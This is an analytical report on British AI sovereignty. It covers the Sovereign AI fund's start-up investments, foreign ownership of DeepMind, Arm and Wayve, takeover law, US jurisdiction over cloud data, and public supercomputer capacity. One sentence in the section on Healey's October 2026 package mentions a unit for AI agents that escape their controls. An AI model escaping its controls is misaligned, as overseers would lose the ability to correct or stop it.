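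The rest of the offer is harder for a private investor to match. Each start-up can get up to one million free GPU hours on public supercomputers. A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI work, and a million GPU hours is roughly a thousand of them running for six weeks. Companies that receive investment also get visa decisions within one working day and ten free visas for researchers. The law firm Lewis Silkin puts the cost of each visa at between £3,000 and £14,000, so a company that used all ten could save up to £140,000. Companies in the fund can also get help with regulation and with finding government customers.

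Kendall also said at the launch that the fund will pay the legal fees of start-ups registered abroad that want to "flip" and become British limited companies. This may bring some companies home, but they could later move their registration abroad again.

Some companies have received supercomputer time without an investment. In return, the fund has asked some of them for a right of first refusal, which lets it invest when they next raise money. Kendall counted five such deals in April. The deals give the public a chance to profit from companies it helped early, but they don't give the fund more money to invest. If one of these companies later raised £300 million, a £10 million investment would buy only a thirtieth of the round.

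### The companies it has backed

The first investment was in Callosum, a London company founded by two Cambridge PhDs. Its software makes different types of chip work together as one system, according to the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. Two later investments were in chip designers. OLIX is developing chips for running AI models, each specialised for part of the job, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026). Fractile is trying to make AI hardware faster and cheaper to run, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026).

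Ineffable Intelligence is the fund's boldest investment in AI models. Its founder, David Silver, previously led Google DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. He helped create AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players at the board game Go. The company aims to build AI that learns from its own experience, without copying human knowledge.

Three other companies use AI for science. Isomorphic Labs designs drugs. CuspAI, in Cambridge, is building what Sovereign AI (2026) calls a search engine for new materials, which might improve batteries or semiconductors. Potential Sciences trains AI on the laws of physics because laboratory data on chemicals is slow and expensive to collect, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026).

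The most recent investment is in Agon, which is building a virtual battlefield for training and testing military AI. The government's National Security Strategic Investment Fund invested in the same round, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026). Agon has a second office in Berlin, and one of its founders describes its work as "in Europe, for Europe". That fits Kendall's idea of working with middle powers better than the idea of a purely British industry.

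In the previous section's hospital example, Callosum might let the data centre use a wider range of chips, and OLIX or Fractile might one day design some of them, though foreign factories would probably still make them. Ineffable is working on the model layer, but a system that discovers new knowledge is not an obvious replacement for one that summarises patients' notes. The science companies could produce better medicines without changing the hospital's AI supply.

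Two of the six start-ups that received only supercomputer time in April are more directly useful for AI sovereignty. Doubleword makes tools for running AI models inside an organisation's own secure systems, which reduces the organisation's need for foreign cloud companies. Cosine builds coding models for defence and regulated industries that can run without outside connections. The other four are Prima Mente (brain disease), Cursive (AI agents that learn from use), Twig Bio (microbes for manufacturing) and Odyssey (models that simulate the physical world).

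In December, Doubleword won a £2 million contract to give the government access to leading open-weight models on British infrastructure, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). This access is close to the backup the hospital needs. The contract came from the fund's purchasing scheme and probably cost less than many of the fund's shareholdings.

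### Isomorphic Labs and the meaning of "British"

The government says the start-ups it supports have their founders, leadership, operating headquarters or a large share of their staff in Britain. Under this wording, a company needs only one of these, and the list does not include ownership.

In explaining its investment in Isomorphic Labs, Sovereign AI (2026) described the founders it looks for as "built and anchored in the UK". Isomorphic easily fits that description, since it is based in London and led by Demis Hassabis, the British Nobel laureate who co-founded DeepMind. But it grew out of Google DeepMind in 2021, and Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026) treats it as part of Alphabet, Google's American parent company.

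Endole's *Isomorphic Labs Limited*, using company-register data from December 2025, lists Alphabet as the "person with significant control". In British law this usually means an owner with more than a quarter of the shares or votes. The investment round that the British fund joined in May 2026 probably did not weaken Alphabet's control. Isomorphic Labs (2026) said the American firm Thrive Capital led the round, with money from Alphabet and its investment arms GV and CapitalG. MGX of Abu Dhabi and Temasek of Singapore also took part.

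Britain still gains from having Isomorphic in London. The company employs scientists there, and some may leave to start their own companies. If its drugs succeed, the state's shares will rise in value wherever the company is based. But if Alphabet wanted to move the research to California, the fund's small shareholding would give ministers little say. The investment makes more sense as a bet on growth than as a way to gain control.

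Odyssey is another hard case. British researchers founded it, and it has a significant team in Britain, but it also operates in California. The government's test depends on where founders are based, not their nationality, so Odyssey's claim to be British rests mainly on its team in Britain.

A stricter rule that refused every company with large foreign investors would exclude many of the most successful ones, because British start-ups often turn to American investors when they need hundreds of millions of pounds. CapitalG, for example, has also invested in Fractile. The fund could instead allow foreign investment in companies and ask for a promise about where the research takes place, which would protect jobs and expertise better than a test of where the founders live.

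### How far £500 million goes

The fund's original budget of £500 million equals about one month of the venture capital that British AI start-ups raised in 2025, which totalled about £6 billion. If the money lasts four years, it comes to £125 million a year, about 2 per cent of the 2025 total. The gap is widening, because start-ups raised more than £3 billion in the first three months of 2026.

In another answer titled *Sovereign AI Fund*, Narayan (2026) said that the £500 million covers research funding and other help as well as shareholdings. The government has announced a £282 million offer for research and development. If that comes out of the £500 million, £218 million is left for shareholdings and everything else, enough for about 22 investments of £10 million. Boardwave treats the research money as separate and expects the fund to back roughly 25 companies, which £500 million would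 cover at £20 million each. The fund's spokesman declined to set a target.

The table compares possible investments with the total each company raised, using an exchange rate of $1.35 to the pound from Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026). The fund's actual contributions are secret, so the percentages show only what share of each total £10 million or £20 million would have been.

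| Company | Announced in 2026 | Total raised in the round | Share from £10 million | Share from £20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callosum | 16 April | Undisclosed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 27 April | Reportedly $1.1 billion | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Isomorphic Labs | 12 May | $2.1 billion | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| CuspAI | July | $450 million | 3% | 6% |
| OLIX | 30 July | Nine-figure sum | Unknown | Unknown |
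| Potential Sciences | 5 November | Eight-figure sum | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fractile | 11 November | Over £500 million | Under 2% | Under 4% |
| Agon | 23 November | $70 million | 19% | 39% |

These are shares of the new money, so the state's share of each company would be smaller. Fractile's investors valued it at more than £5 billion, so even £20 million would buy less than 0.4 per cent of it. The same sum would buy about 6 per cent of Agon, which its investors valued at $450 million.

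Ineffable and Isomorphic could almost certainly have raised their money without the British state. The fund can still profit from such investments, but it can't claim that its cash kept the companies alive or in Britain. The same amount could matter much more to a small company that private investors haven't noticed yet.

### What happens if a company is sold or leaves

If an American company offered to buy Fractile and most of its shareholders wanted to accept, a shareholder with less than 1 per cent of the votes couldn't stop them. Under British company law, it takes more than 25 per cent to block a special resolution, such as a change to the company's constitution. Start-up investors also often agree to a "drag-along" clause, which forces small shareholders to sell if enough of the others do. The state would probably lose its stake in return for its share of the price, and might make a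 large profit from the outcome the fund exists to prevent.

A government can negotiate for stronger powers, such as a golden share, which gives its owner a veto over certain decisions however few ordinary shares it holds. The US government has one in US Steel, according to *AI sovereignty and the Intel precedent* (Ramsay, Skene and colleagues, 2025). No golden share, veto or condition about location has come to light in Sovereign AI's investments, but one may exist, because investment contracts are usually private. In April the law firm Bristows wrote in *State capital meets supercomputing* that it was unclear what terms the fund would seek, and that other national funds often ask companies to keep their research in the country.

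In June, a member of the House of Lords asked what the government would do to keep successful companies headquartered in Britain. The minister cited public supercomputers, government contracts and AI growth zones (areas with special support for data centres) as reasons for them to stay, but mentioned no binding condition.

The fund's promise to invest on market terms makes it hard to obtain a veto over a company's future sale. A founder with several offers can turn down an investor who wants one, and the companies most worth keeping tend to have the most offers. The state has more bargaining power when it offers help that private investors can't, such as supercomputer time. Applicants for that time already have to show substantial AI research in Britain, according to Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*. The government could go further and require a company to repay the value of the time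 if it moved its research abroad within, say, five years. This would make leaving more expensive, though it would not stop a determined buyer.

National security law also gives ministers powers over some takeovers, whether or not the state owns shares. Investors may have to notify the government before gaining control of a company that uses AI for advanced robotics, cyber security or tracking people, as Russell-Cooke's *Investing in AI companies* explains.

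### Is the fund worth having?

Speed was Kendall's main argument for the fund. She said that passing a law can take a year, and that the Online Safety Act took about eight, because decisions move between too many departments and people without the right experience. Tech.eu reported that some venture capitalists worried the fund would also be slow and bureaucratic. The fund made eight investments in just over seven months, which suggests otherwise, but it is too early to know whether they were good.

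Supporters also hope that public money will attract private money. Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) argues that British companies have too often had to raise capital abroad, and that early support can draw in investors and help keep companies in Britain. A state investment could reassure investors in a company like Agon, since it suggests that the government takes the technology seriously and may become a customer. The state's investment in Isomorphic probably made little difference to Thrive or Temasek when they considered investing in the company.

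The best argument for the fund is probably the help that comes with the money. A young company may need chips and researchers more urgently than another few million pounds, and the state can provide both quickly. This help matters most to small companies, whereas Ineffable could pay for a million GPU hours itself.

Critics doubt that the fund addresses the right problem. *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*, by the law firm Travers Smith, argues that Britain has enough money for new companies but too little for those that are growing. A £10 million investment won't keep a company in Britain if it needs £300 million to expand. The British Business Bank, which has also invested in Ineffable and Fractile, may be better placed to help growing companies, using the £5 billion from Reeves's plan.

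Another complaint, made by Stuart Lauchlan in a column for the technology site diginomica, is that ministers repeat announcements and put too little money behind them. Ministers presented the £500 million, for example, in the 2025 Spending Review, in their AI investment plans that November, in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* progress report in January 2026, and again in Reeves's March package. A casual reader of the news could have thought the government was spending far more than it was. Policy Connect's *The UK’s £500m Sovereign AI Unit* welcomed the fund but argued that technological leadership needs much more than £500 million.

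On size, the fund argues that Britain should concentrate its money where it can win rather than try to outspend larger economies. That is a sensible principle, but the fund has followed it only loosely. Its priorities range from chips and new kinds of model to drug discovery and AI safety, and it usually makes small investments. To concentrate its money, it might choose two or three layers of the AI stack and invest more in each. As for the repetition, the fund has at least started spending the money, and the next government added more.

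### What Healey added in October 2026

On 24 October, four days before his first Budget, John Healey announced an additional £60 million for the fund to invest directly in British AI companies. HM Treasury said the fund would also expand into physical and industrial AI, which covers robotics, autonomous systems and advanced manufacturing. A further £60 million would go to its purchasing scheme, according to *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026).

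The Budget confirmed the £60 million for the fund (Koopman 2026, *Budget 2026*), but when the Cabinet Office announced the investment in Agon in November, it put the additional backing at £140 million. The larger figure may include an £80 million increase in the purchasing scheme's budget, which rose from £100 million in September to £180 million in December. Adding that increase to the £60 million for investments gives £140 million, though this total is £20 million more than the two sums announced in October. The fund's website, Sovereign AI, now gives the fund's size as more than £600 million, which fits the larger figure better.

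Even at £140 million, the increase is only slightly more than British AI start-ups raised from private investors in an average week of 2025. Healey kept Reeves's fund and made it somewhat bigger, but did not change what it could do if a company left.

His wider AI package was worth more than £700 million, most of it for security. The package included £120 million for the AI Security Institute, £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, £60 million for cyber defence and £40 million for a unit to deal with AI agents that escape their controls. The largest item was £165 million for protection against biological threats, including a new laboratory that will use AI to detect them.

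OpenAI and Anthropic promised the laboratory up to £200 million in support, mainly credits for using their models. That is more than three times the new money for investing in British companies. The offer will let the laboratory, a new British security institution, start work with some of the best AI available, but also gives it a reason to build its systems around two American suppliers. To avoid depending on them, the laboratory would need to test other models from the start, while the American ones are still free.

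## DeepMind, Arm and Wayve: British firms with foreign owners and investors

In her lecture, Reeves said that businesses like DeepMind, Wayve and Arm protect British interests by keeping British companies at the frontier of AI. But DeepMind belongs to Google, the Japanese investment group SoftBank controls Arm, and many of Wayve's investors are foreign. All three employ skilled people in Britain. They differ a lot in how far they reduce the country's dependence, and this has little to do with where they were founded.

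### DeepMind and Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its own research group, Google Brain, and Hassabis runs the combined Google DeepMind from London. It develops Gemini, Google's family of frontier models, so some of the world's most advanced AI research happens in Britain.

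Google decides who can use those models, at what price and in which countries. It released Bard, Gemini's predecessor, in Britain and the United States in March 2023, but not in the EU until July. Britain benefited from that decision but had no say in it. If the US government restricted foreign access to Gemini, as it did with two Anthropic models in June 2026, Google would have to comply, regardless of how many of the researchers worked in London.

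DeepMind's founders tried to keep some control when they sold to Google, reportedly on condition that it would never use their technology for weapons. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. An owner can abandon a condition like that at any time unless someone outside the company can enforce it.

DeepMind probably could not have stayed independent, though. It lost £477 million in 2019, nearly as much as the Sovereign AI fund's original budget, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts. No British investor was likely to cover losses of that size for a laboratory with hardly any products to sell.

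### Arm and SoftBank

Arm began in 1990 as a joint venture between Acorn, a Cambridge computer maker, and two American companies, one of them Apple. It designs processors and licenses the designs to other companies, which usually pay a fee for every chip they make. More than 99 per cent of the smartphones sold in the year to March 2026 used its technology, according to Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026). Its customers include Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Alphabet, Google's parent company.

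SoftBank bought Arm in 2016 for £24 billion, or about $32 billion. It agreed to sell the company to Nvidia in 2020, but the sale collapsed in 2022 after regulators in several countries objected. SoftBank then listed Arm on Nasdaq in New York in September 2023, although British ministers had lobbied for London. It still holds 86 per cent of the shares, according to *Arm Holdings ADR (ARM)*, a page on the finance site Investing.com, which values the holding at $230 billion, about seven times what SoftBank paid for the whole company.

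SoftBank uses its control of Arm. Its founder, Masayoshi Son, chairs Arm's board and the committee that recommends the chief executive's pay. Only four of the eight directors are independent, which Nasdaq allows because Arm has a controlling shareholder. The chief executive, Rene Haas, became vice chairman of SoftBank on 1 December 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *Arm CEO Rene Haas Affirms Long-Term Commitment*. He already had a second job running a SoftBank business that manages some of its other companies, and Arm warned investors that this job could create conflicts of interest.

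The British government has some power over Arm even though a Japanese company owns most of it. Arm's *Form 20-F* (2025), a filing for American investors, shows that it is still an English company with its main office in Cambridge. Arm needs export licences under both British and American rules to sell some of its most powerful designs to China, so British ministers can influence where some of its products go. Arm has coped by offering Chinese customers weaker processors that fall below the limits.

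Arm is the nearest thing Britain has to the indispensable supplier that Kendall wanted. But it gets 57 per cent of its revenue from five customers, and a ban on sales to big American companies could ruin it. Customers that already had Arm's designs could keep using them for a while and start moving to RISC-V, a rival chip standard that is free to use.

### Graphcore's sale and Wayve's investors

Graphcore, founded in Bristol in 2016, set out to make AI chips to compete with Nvidia's. It raised about $700 million, and in 2020 investors valued it at $2.8 billion. By late 2023 it had warned that it needed new money to stay in business. SoftBank bought it in July 2024 for a reported $600 million, less than its investors had put in.

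Graphcore had too few customers, as well as the problem usually cited, that a British chip company can't raise enough money at home. Its sales in 2022 were just $2.7 million, and investors anywhere would hesitate to put hundreds of millions more into a company selling so little. *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week* praised Bristol as the home of Graphcore and of the Isambard supercomputer, but didn't mention that SoftBank owns Graphcore or that the state had filled its newest Isambard machine with Nvidia's chips.

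Wayve has not been sold. The company, which two Cambridge PhD students started in 2017, makes software that learns to drive from experience. In February 2026 Wayve (2026) announced that it had raised $1.2 billion at a valuation of $8.6 billion. Four of the 14 investors it named are British: Balderton, Baillie Gifford, Schroders Capital and the British Business Bank. The foreign investors include the car makers Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis, as well as Microsoft, Nvidia and Uber.

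At that valuation, $1.2 billion buys about 14 per cent of the company, shared among all those investors, so they did not gain control. SoftBank may have more influence than most because it led the previous round, of $1.05 billion in 2024, and one of its funds co-led this one. Wayve has raised $2.8 billion in total, according to Zawya's *UK self-driving startup Wayve raises $1.2bln from investors including Mercedes, Stellantis*.

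Foreign backers can even make Wayve a little less dependent on any one chip supplier. The chip companies AMD, Arm and Qualcomm later invested another $60 million, and The Next Web's *AMD, Arm, and Qualcomm invest $60M in Wayve* says that Wayve now has links to makers of almost every kind of chip used in cars. If Nvidia doubled its prices, Wayve would have other suppliers to turn to. But Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm are all American, so a single US government order could affect all three.

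SoftBank controls Arm, owns Graphcore and has a stake in Wayve. If it needed cash quickly, several of Britain's best-known AI companies could get new owners at about the same time.

### Five ways for a firm to be British

Arm's investment in Wayve is hard to classify as British or foreign. The money came from a Cambridge company, but most of any profit will belong to a Japanese one. People judge whether a firm is British by its founders and staff, its headquarters, its shareholders, the law that binds it, or who controls its product, and these criteria often give different answers.

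| Firm | Founders and staff | Headquarters | Shareholders | Law that binds the firm | Who controls the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Founded in London, with staff there and abroad | London, under a Californian parent | Google's parent company | British, and American through Google | Google |
| Arm | Founded in Cambridge, with staff worldwide | Cambridge | SoftBank, 86% | British, plus American export and stock-market rules | Arm, under a board chaired by SoftBank's founder |
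| Wayve | Founded in Cambridge, with staff in Britain and abroad | London | A mixture of British and foreign investors | British, plus the rules of countries where it operates | Wayve |
| Graphcore | Founded in Bristol | Bristol | SoftBank | British | SoftBank |

Where a company's staff work matters most for jobs and tax. An engineer in Cambridge pays British income tax whoever owns the company. A headquarters adds senior jobs and work for local lawyers and accountants, and it probably makes the next laboratory more likely to open nearby. Corporation tax is less predictable, because a multinational has some choice over which subsidiary owns the patents and records the profit. Shareholders collect the rise in a company's value, so most of Arm's gain since 2016 has gone to SoftBank.

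In a supply shock, Britain's access to a product depends on who can stop its supply and which government can give that person orders. DeepMind does badly on both counts, despite its London staff and British chief executive. Wayve does well, although it still needs foreign chips. Foreign shareholders matter mainly because a controlling owner can, for example, replace the board or move the patents abroad.

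A company can also come under another country's law without moving its staff. American investors sometimes ask a British start-up to create a new parent company in the United States. The engineers stay in Cambridge and the tax authorities may notice little difference, but the US government gains authority over the parent. This may hardly affect jobs, but in a dispute over access to technology it could matter more than closing an office.

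After a shock, the staff become important again because they know how to build a replacement. Kendall cited Inmos, a chip company with headquarters in Bristol and a factory in Newport, which the Callaghan government backed with £50 million in the 1970s. Its former employees later helped to build Arm. She did not mention that the Thatcher government sold Inmos in 1984, or that a Franco-Italian chipmaker bought it five years later. The skills stayed in Britain long after the company was sold abroad. But it takes years to turn skills into a new product, and DeepMind's researchers could not take Gemini with them if they left.

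### What the National Security and Investment Act can stop

The state's main legal tool is the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which came into force in January 2022. It lets ministers examine purchases of companies, and of assets such as patents, that might harm national security. Buyers must notify the government before taking more than 25 per cent of a company in any of 17 sensitive areas, which include certain uses of AI, computing hardware and quantum technology. Ministers can also examine smaller stakes that give the buyer real influence. The rules apply to British buyers too.

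Officials have 30 working days to consider a notification. If they have concerns, the government "calls in" the deal for a detailed review of 30 working days. It can extend the review by another 45 working days, or longer if the buyer agrees, according to White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026). The government called in 60 deals in the year to March 2026, including four that nobody had notified. It can call in a deal up to five years after it closes.

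A review can end in a legally binding final order. The government can use the order to set conditions on a deal, block it or unwind it if it has already gone through, according to *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022). Conditions can include stronger information security and limits on moving intellectual property or data, according to the law firm Katten (2026).

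Ministers use these powers sparingly. Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) reports that companies sent in 1,324 notifications in 2025–26. The government made nine final orders, down from 17 the year before, and blocked one deal, according to Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026). Five of the orders involved advanced materials and three involved data infrastructure.

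The government has used the Act to examine AI deals. AI was the fifth most common sector for call-ins in 2024–25, according to Mondaq's *Developing trends from the latest annual report*. The public rarely learns which companies were involved, because ministers have to publish a notice only when they make a final order. In July 2022, in one of the public cases closest to AI, the government stopped the University of Manchester from licensing machine-vision technology to a Chinese company.

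The Act was already in force when SoftBank bought Graphcore, and the sale went ahead. The Act covers security risks and gives ministers no general power to keep companies British-owned. In November 2022 ministers ordered Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, to sell most of its stake in a Newport chip factory, which Inmos had built. An American company bought the factory. Chinese investment still gets particular scrutiny, according to HSF Kramer (2026). That may be the right priority for preventing spying, but in AI Britain depends most on the United States, and American buyers tend to worry ministers much less.

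Planned reforms would require notification of fewer AI deals but more deals involving data centres and advanced materials, according to Goodwin. The AI change would reduce paperwork for many harmless companies, but it would also make it easier to miss another company like DeepMind, which in 2014 was small and whose importance few people in government could have seen.

Ministers can also accept promises from a buyer. When SoftBank bought Arm, it gave legally binding undertakings to keep the headquarters in Cambridge and at least double the number of British staff within five years. The undertakings expired in September 2021. Six months later, Arm announced plans to cut up to 15 per cent of its workforce, mostly in Britain and the United States.

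### Finding more growth capital at home

Fewer companies would need a foreign owner if more of the money for large funding rounds came from Britain. Reeves said she was redirecting savings "stuck" in pension funds and ISAs (tax-free savings accounts) towards growing businesses. In the Mansion House Accord of May 2025, 17 pension providers aimed to put at least 10 per cent of their main funds into private assets by 2030, half of it in Britain. Private assets include property and infrastructure as well as start-ups, so AI companies will receive only part of the money.

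She also pointed to London's new stock market listing rules. Since July 2024, founders have been able to keep more voting power after a listing, and companies have been able to make large acquisitions without shareholder approval. These rules might attract a company like Arm and benefit the City, but that would do little for sovereignty, because Americans can buy shares in London as easily as in New York, and Arm remained an English company after listing in the US.

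The British Business Bank has more direct influence, since it can invest in a company that would otherwise turn to a foreign investor. Kendall said it invests £2 billion a year. Wayve alone has raised slightly more than that since it was founded. The bank's biggest commitment ever, £150 million, is going to a new fund for British AI hardware run by Playground Global, an American investment firm. Playground knows the chip business well, so this is probably a good use of the money, but Americans will help choose which British companies receive it.

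Kendall also said that almost half of Europe's venture capital in 2026 had gone to Britain. That figure doesn't show where the money came from. The largest rounds give a better idea. Ten of the 14 investors that Wayve named are foreign, and an American firm led the Isomorphic Labs round. Investors seldom publish how much each put in, so counting names gives only a rough picture of the foreign share.

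### Should Britain limit foreign ownership?

Foreign owners have often been good for the companies they bought. Arm's research and development spending rose from $2.1 billion to $2.9 billion in the year to March 2026, and its average workforce grew from 7,676 to 9,024. Google covered DeepMind's losses for years, and Graphcore might well have closed if SoftBank had not bought it.

A ban on foreign takeovers would also hurt companies that have no buyer yet. Early investors often make their money when a larger company, frequently an American one, buys the start-up. If the government blocked foreign buyers, these investors would pay less for shares in British start-ups, and some founders would register their companies abroad from the beginning.

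The objection to foreign control is that a firm may have to obey another government before Britain's. This risk is serious for DeepMind, whose parent, Google, is subject to the US government. It is smaller for Arm, because British export law still applies there, and smallest for Wayve, which no single foreign company is known to control. Treating all foreign investment the same way would penalise Wayve for a risk that comes mainly from owners like Google.

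It would make more sense to let foreigners buy shares freely and to be strict about legal jurisdiction and control only in the few companies whose products Britain could not quickly replace. When ministers review a takeover of such a company on security grounds, they could approve it on condition that the company stays registered in Britain and that a British subsidiary holds a working copy of the technology, with the right to keep supplying hospitals and other essential services in an emergency. A buyer would probably offer less under these conditions. If the buyer's own government forbade it to comply, a British court might have to enforce them, but the technology would at least already be in the country. Ministers would have had to impose such conditions on DeepMind when it was taken over in 2014.

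## Computing power: what it means to have data centres in Britain

A British hospital with its own copy of an AI model still needs computers to run it. Reeves's first aim for AI was to have enough computing power at home to avoid "excessive dependencies". Building data centres in Britain could still leave the country dependent on others. A data centre in Slough may belong to an American company, which has to obey American courts and uses chips that no British factory could replace.

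### Location, ownership, jurisdiction and chips

The hospital from the earlier sections summarises its patients' notes with an American model that runs in a data centre in Britain. Calling that data centre British could mean that the machines are in Britain, that a British organisation owns them, that no foreign government can give the operator orders, or that Britain could replace the chips. Each would protect the hospital from a different risk.

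| Question | What a British answer protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the machines? | Cut cables, slow connections, and power cuts or seizures in another country | A foreign owner switches them off remotely |
| Who owns and runs them? | An operator that raises prices or serves bigger customers first | The maker of the model withdraws it |
| Whose laws bind the operator? | Foreign orders to hand over data or drop a customer | The operator goes bankrupt |
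| Who supplies the chips? | A ban or shortage that prevents repairs and expansion | The electricity fails, or the model disappears |

Having data centres in Britain helps most with physical disruption. If a ship's anchor cuts an undersea cable, a British hospital can still reach a data centre in Slough. Ministers can also send someone to the site, and Parliament could let them take it over in an emergency, though this would help less if the operator can lock the machines from Seattle.

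Ownership matters most in a shortage. Microsoft's finance chief said in October 2024 that demand for its cloud services exceeded its capacity, according to *How to power AI*, a report by Robinson and Asthana Gibson (2025) for the Social Market Foundation, a cross-party think tank. When capacity runs short, the owner decides who waits, and a hospital in Leeds is a tiny customer compared with OpenAI. A government that is also a customer has only what Turobov called "rented access", because someone else can revise the terms. It may also be unable to audit the system it uses.

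British customers have few large alternatives to Microsoft and Amazon. The campaign group ARTICLE 19 (2026), citing the competition regulator, told Andy Burnham in July that the two companies hold more than three-quarters of the British cloud market.

### How American law reaches a data centre in Britain

In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, which the company kept in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, arguing that the warrant did not apply abroad, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress settled the matter in March 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider subject to US jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if it stores the data in another country. An American company therefore has much the same legal duty to produce data held in Slough as data held in Virginia.

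Under the Act, investigators generally need a judge to issue a warrant in a criminal case before they can read the contents of emails or files. Britain and the United States also have an agreement, in force since October 2022, that lets each country's investigators send orders directly to the other's providers. American investigators can't use the agreement to target people in Britain, but they can still use other legal routes, and US intelligence agencies have their own surveillance powers. A defence ministry has more reason to worry about this than an ordinary patient, for whom the risk is small.

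Choosing a British operator reduces the exposure but does not always end it, because US jurisdiction depends on a company's ties to the US as well as on where it is registered. Nscale, a British data-centre company featured in several government announcements, has projects in Britain, Norway and the United States, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*. Its US projects may well give American courts some power over it.

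Encryption protects stored data if the hospital alone holds the key. It helps less with AI, because notes normally have to be decrypted before a model can summarise them, which makes them readable on the operator's machines. Some newer chips can hide data from the operator during processing, but the hospital then has to trust the chip's designer, usually an American company.

The CLOUD Act covers access to data. An order to stop a service would come under other laws, such as export controls. *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026) notes that when a US order led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, they also disappeared from Amazon's cloud. Computers in Britain would have kept running, but without access to those models.

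### Britain's public supercomputers

The state's own computers are British by every test except their chips. Most important is the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers that researchers, start-ups and public bodies can use for free. Its capacity rose from 2 exaFLOPS in 2024 to 21 in 2025, according to the UK government. An exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second. The government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (July 2025) sets a target of 420 exaFLOPS by 2030 and allots more than £1 billion to reach it.

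| Machine | Who runs or hosts it | Status | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | University of Bristol | Running since July 2025 | About 5,400 from Nvidia |
| Zenith | University of Cambridge | Launched June 2026 | AMD, in machines built by Dell |
| Sunrise | UK Atomic Energy Authority, with Cambridge | Under construction in June 2026 | Same design as Zenith |
| National supercomputer | University of Edinburgh | Due in 2027 | Not specified in the roadmap |
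| New AI supercomputer | Not specified at launch | Due in 2030 | A mixture |

Isambard-AI is the largest of those in service, with 5,400 chips according to Hazell, who works for the Bristol centre that runs it. Zenith, a £36 million upgrade to an older Cambridge machine called Dawn, has roughly six times Dawn's performance and will be used for problems such as cancer diagnosis and weather forecasting. Sunrise is for research into fusion energy.

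The last two machines are easy to confuse because the government has promised up to £750 million for each. The Edinburgh one replaces ARCHER2, which scientists use for modelling and simulation as well as AI. The other will combine several kinds of chip and join the AI Research Resource. The UK government says it will also rent some of the capacity it uses, and has earmarked up to £250 million for cloud services. Renting could again raise the questions of ownership and jurisdiction that the public machines avoid.

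In the roadmap, the government promises to buy from a broad range of suppliers to avoid relying too heavily on any one. It has kept to this so far, with Nvidia in Bristol and AMD in Cambridge. If Nvidia had a bad year, AMD could fill some of the gap, but a change in US export policy could affect both companies at once.

### What Isambard-AI could train, and what it could run

To estimate whether Britain could train a leading AI model on Isambard-AI if it had to, suppose the model takes 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Nvidia rates chips of this generation at about 10^15 operations a second each in the arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. In practice, developers get less than half of that, partly because the chips have to wait for data from one another, so 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip is a reasonable estimate.

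1. Dividing 10^26 by 4 × 10^14 gives 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of work for a single chip.
2. That is about 69 million GPU hours.
3. Shared among 5,400 chips, it comes to roughly 12,900 hours, or about 17 and a half months.

Nobody else could use the machine during that time. A start-up can get a million free GPU hours from the state, which is about 1.4 per cent of such a run, or just under eight days' use of the whole machine.

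A real training run does not reach the official capacity of 21 exaFLOPS, at which 10^26 operations would take only 55 days. Divided among 5,400 chips, 21 exaFLOPS is nearly 4 × 10^15 operations a second per chip, about ten times the estimate above. That rate matches the theoretical maximum for a much less precise kind of arithmetic.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders' estimates have typically been too high. A British team that knew everything Anthropic knows might therefore train such a model on Isambard-AI in well under 17 months. But Kaplan attributed most of the recent progress to better algorithms, which a newcomer would have to discover or copy. He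 also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A laboratory runs many experiments before its final training run, and Isambard-AI would have to run those as well.

If the AI Research Resource reaches its 2030 target, the same run would take all of it about four weeks. That would be a big improvement, but the UK government expects the compute needed at the frontier to grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade, and plans to increase its own capacity 20-fold. Kaplan's figures suggest that 10,000 may be too high, but even a hundredfold increase would leave the public machines further behind than they are now.

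Running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it. If the hospital's emergency backup is an open-weight model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time, it needs about two operations per parameter for each token, a chunk of text slightly shorter than a word. Reading a patient's notes and writing the summary might take 5,000 tokens, or 10^15 operations. Chips are less efficient at this than at training, so each might manage 10^14 useful operations a second. Each summary would then occupy one chip for ten seconds, and a million summaries a day would keep about 116 chips busy around the clock. If doctors requested them all within eight hours, the work would take about 350 chips, or 6 per cent of Isambard-AI.

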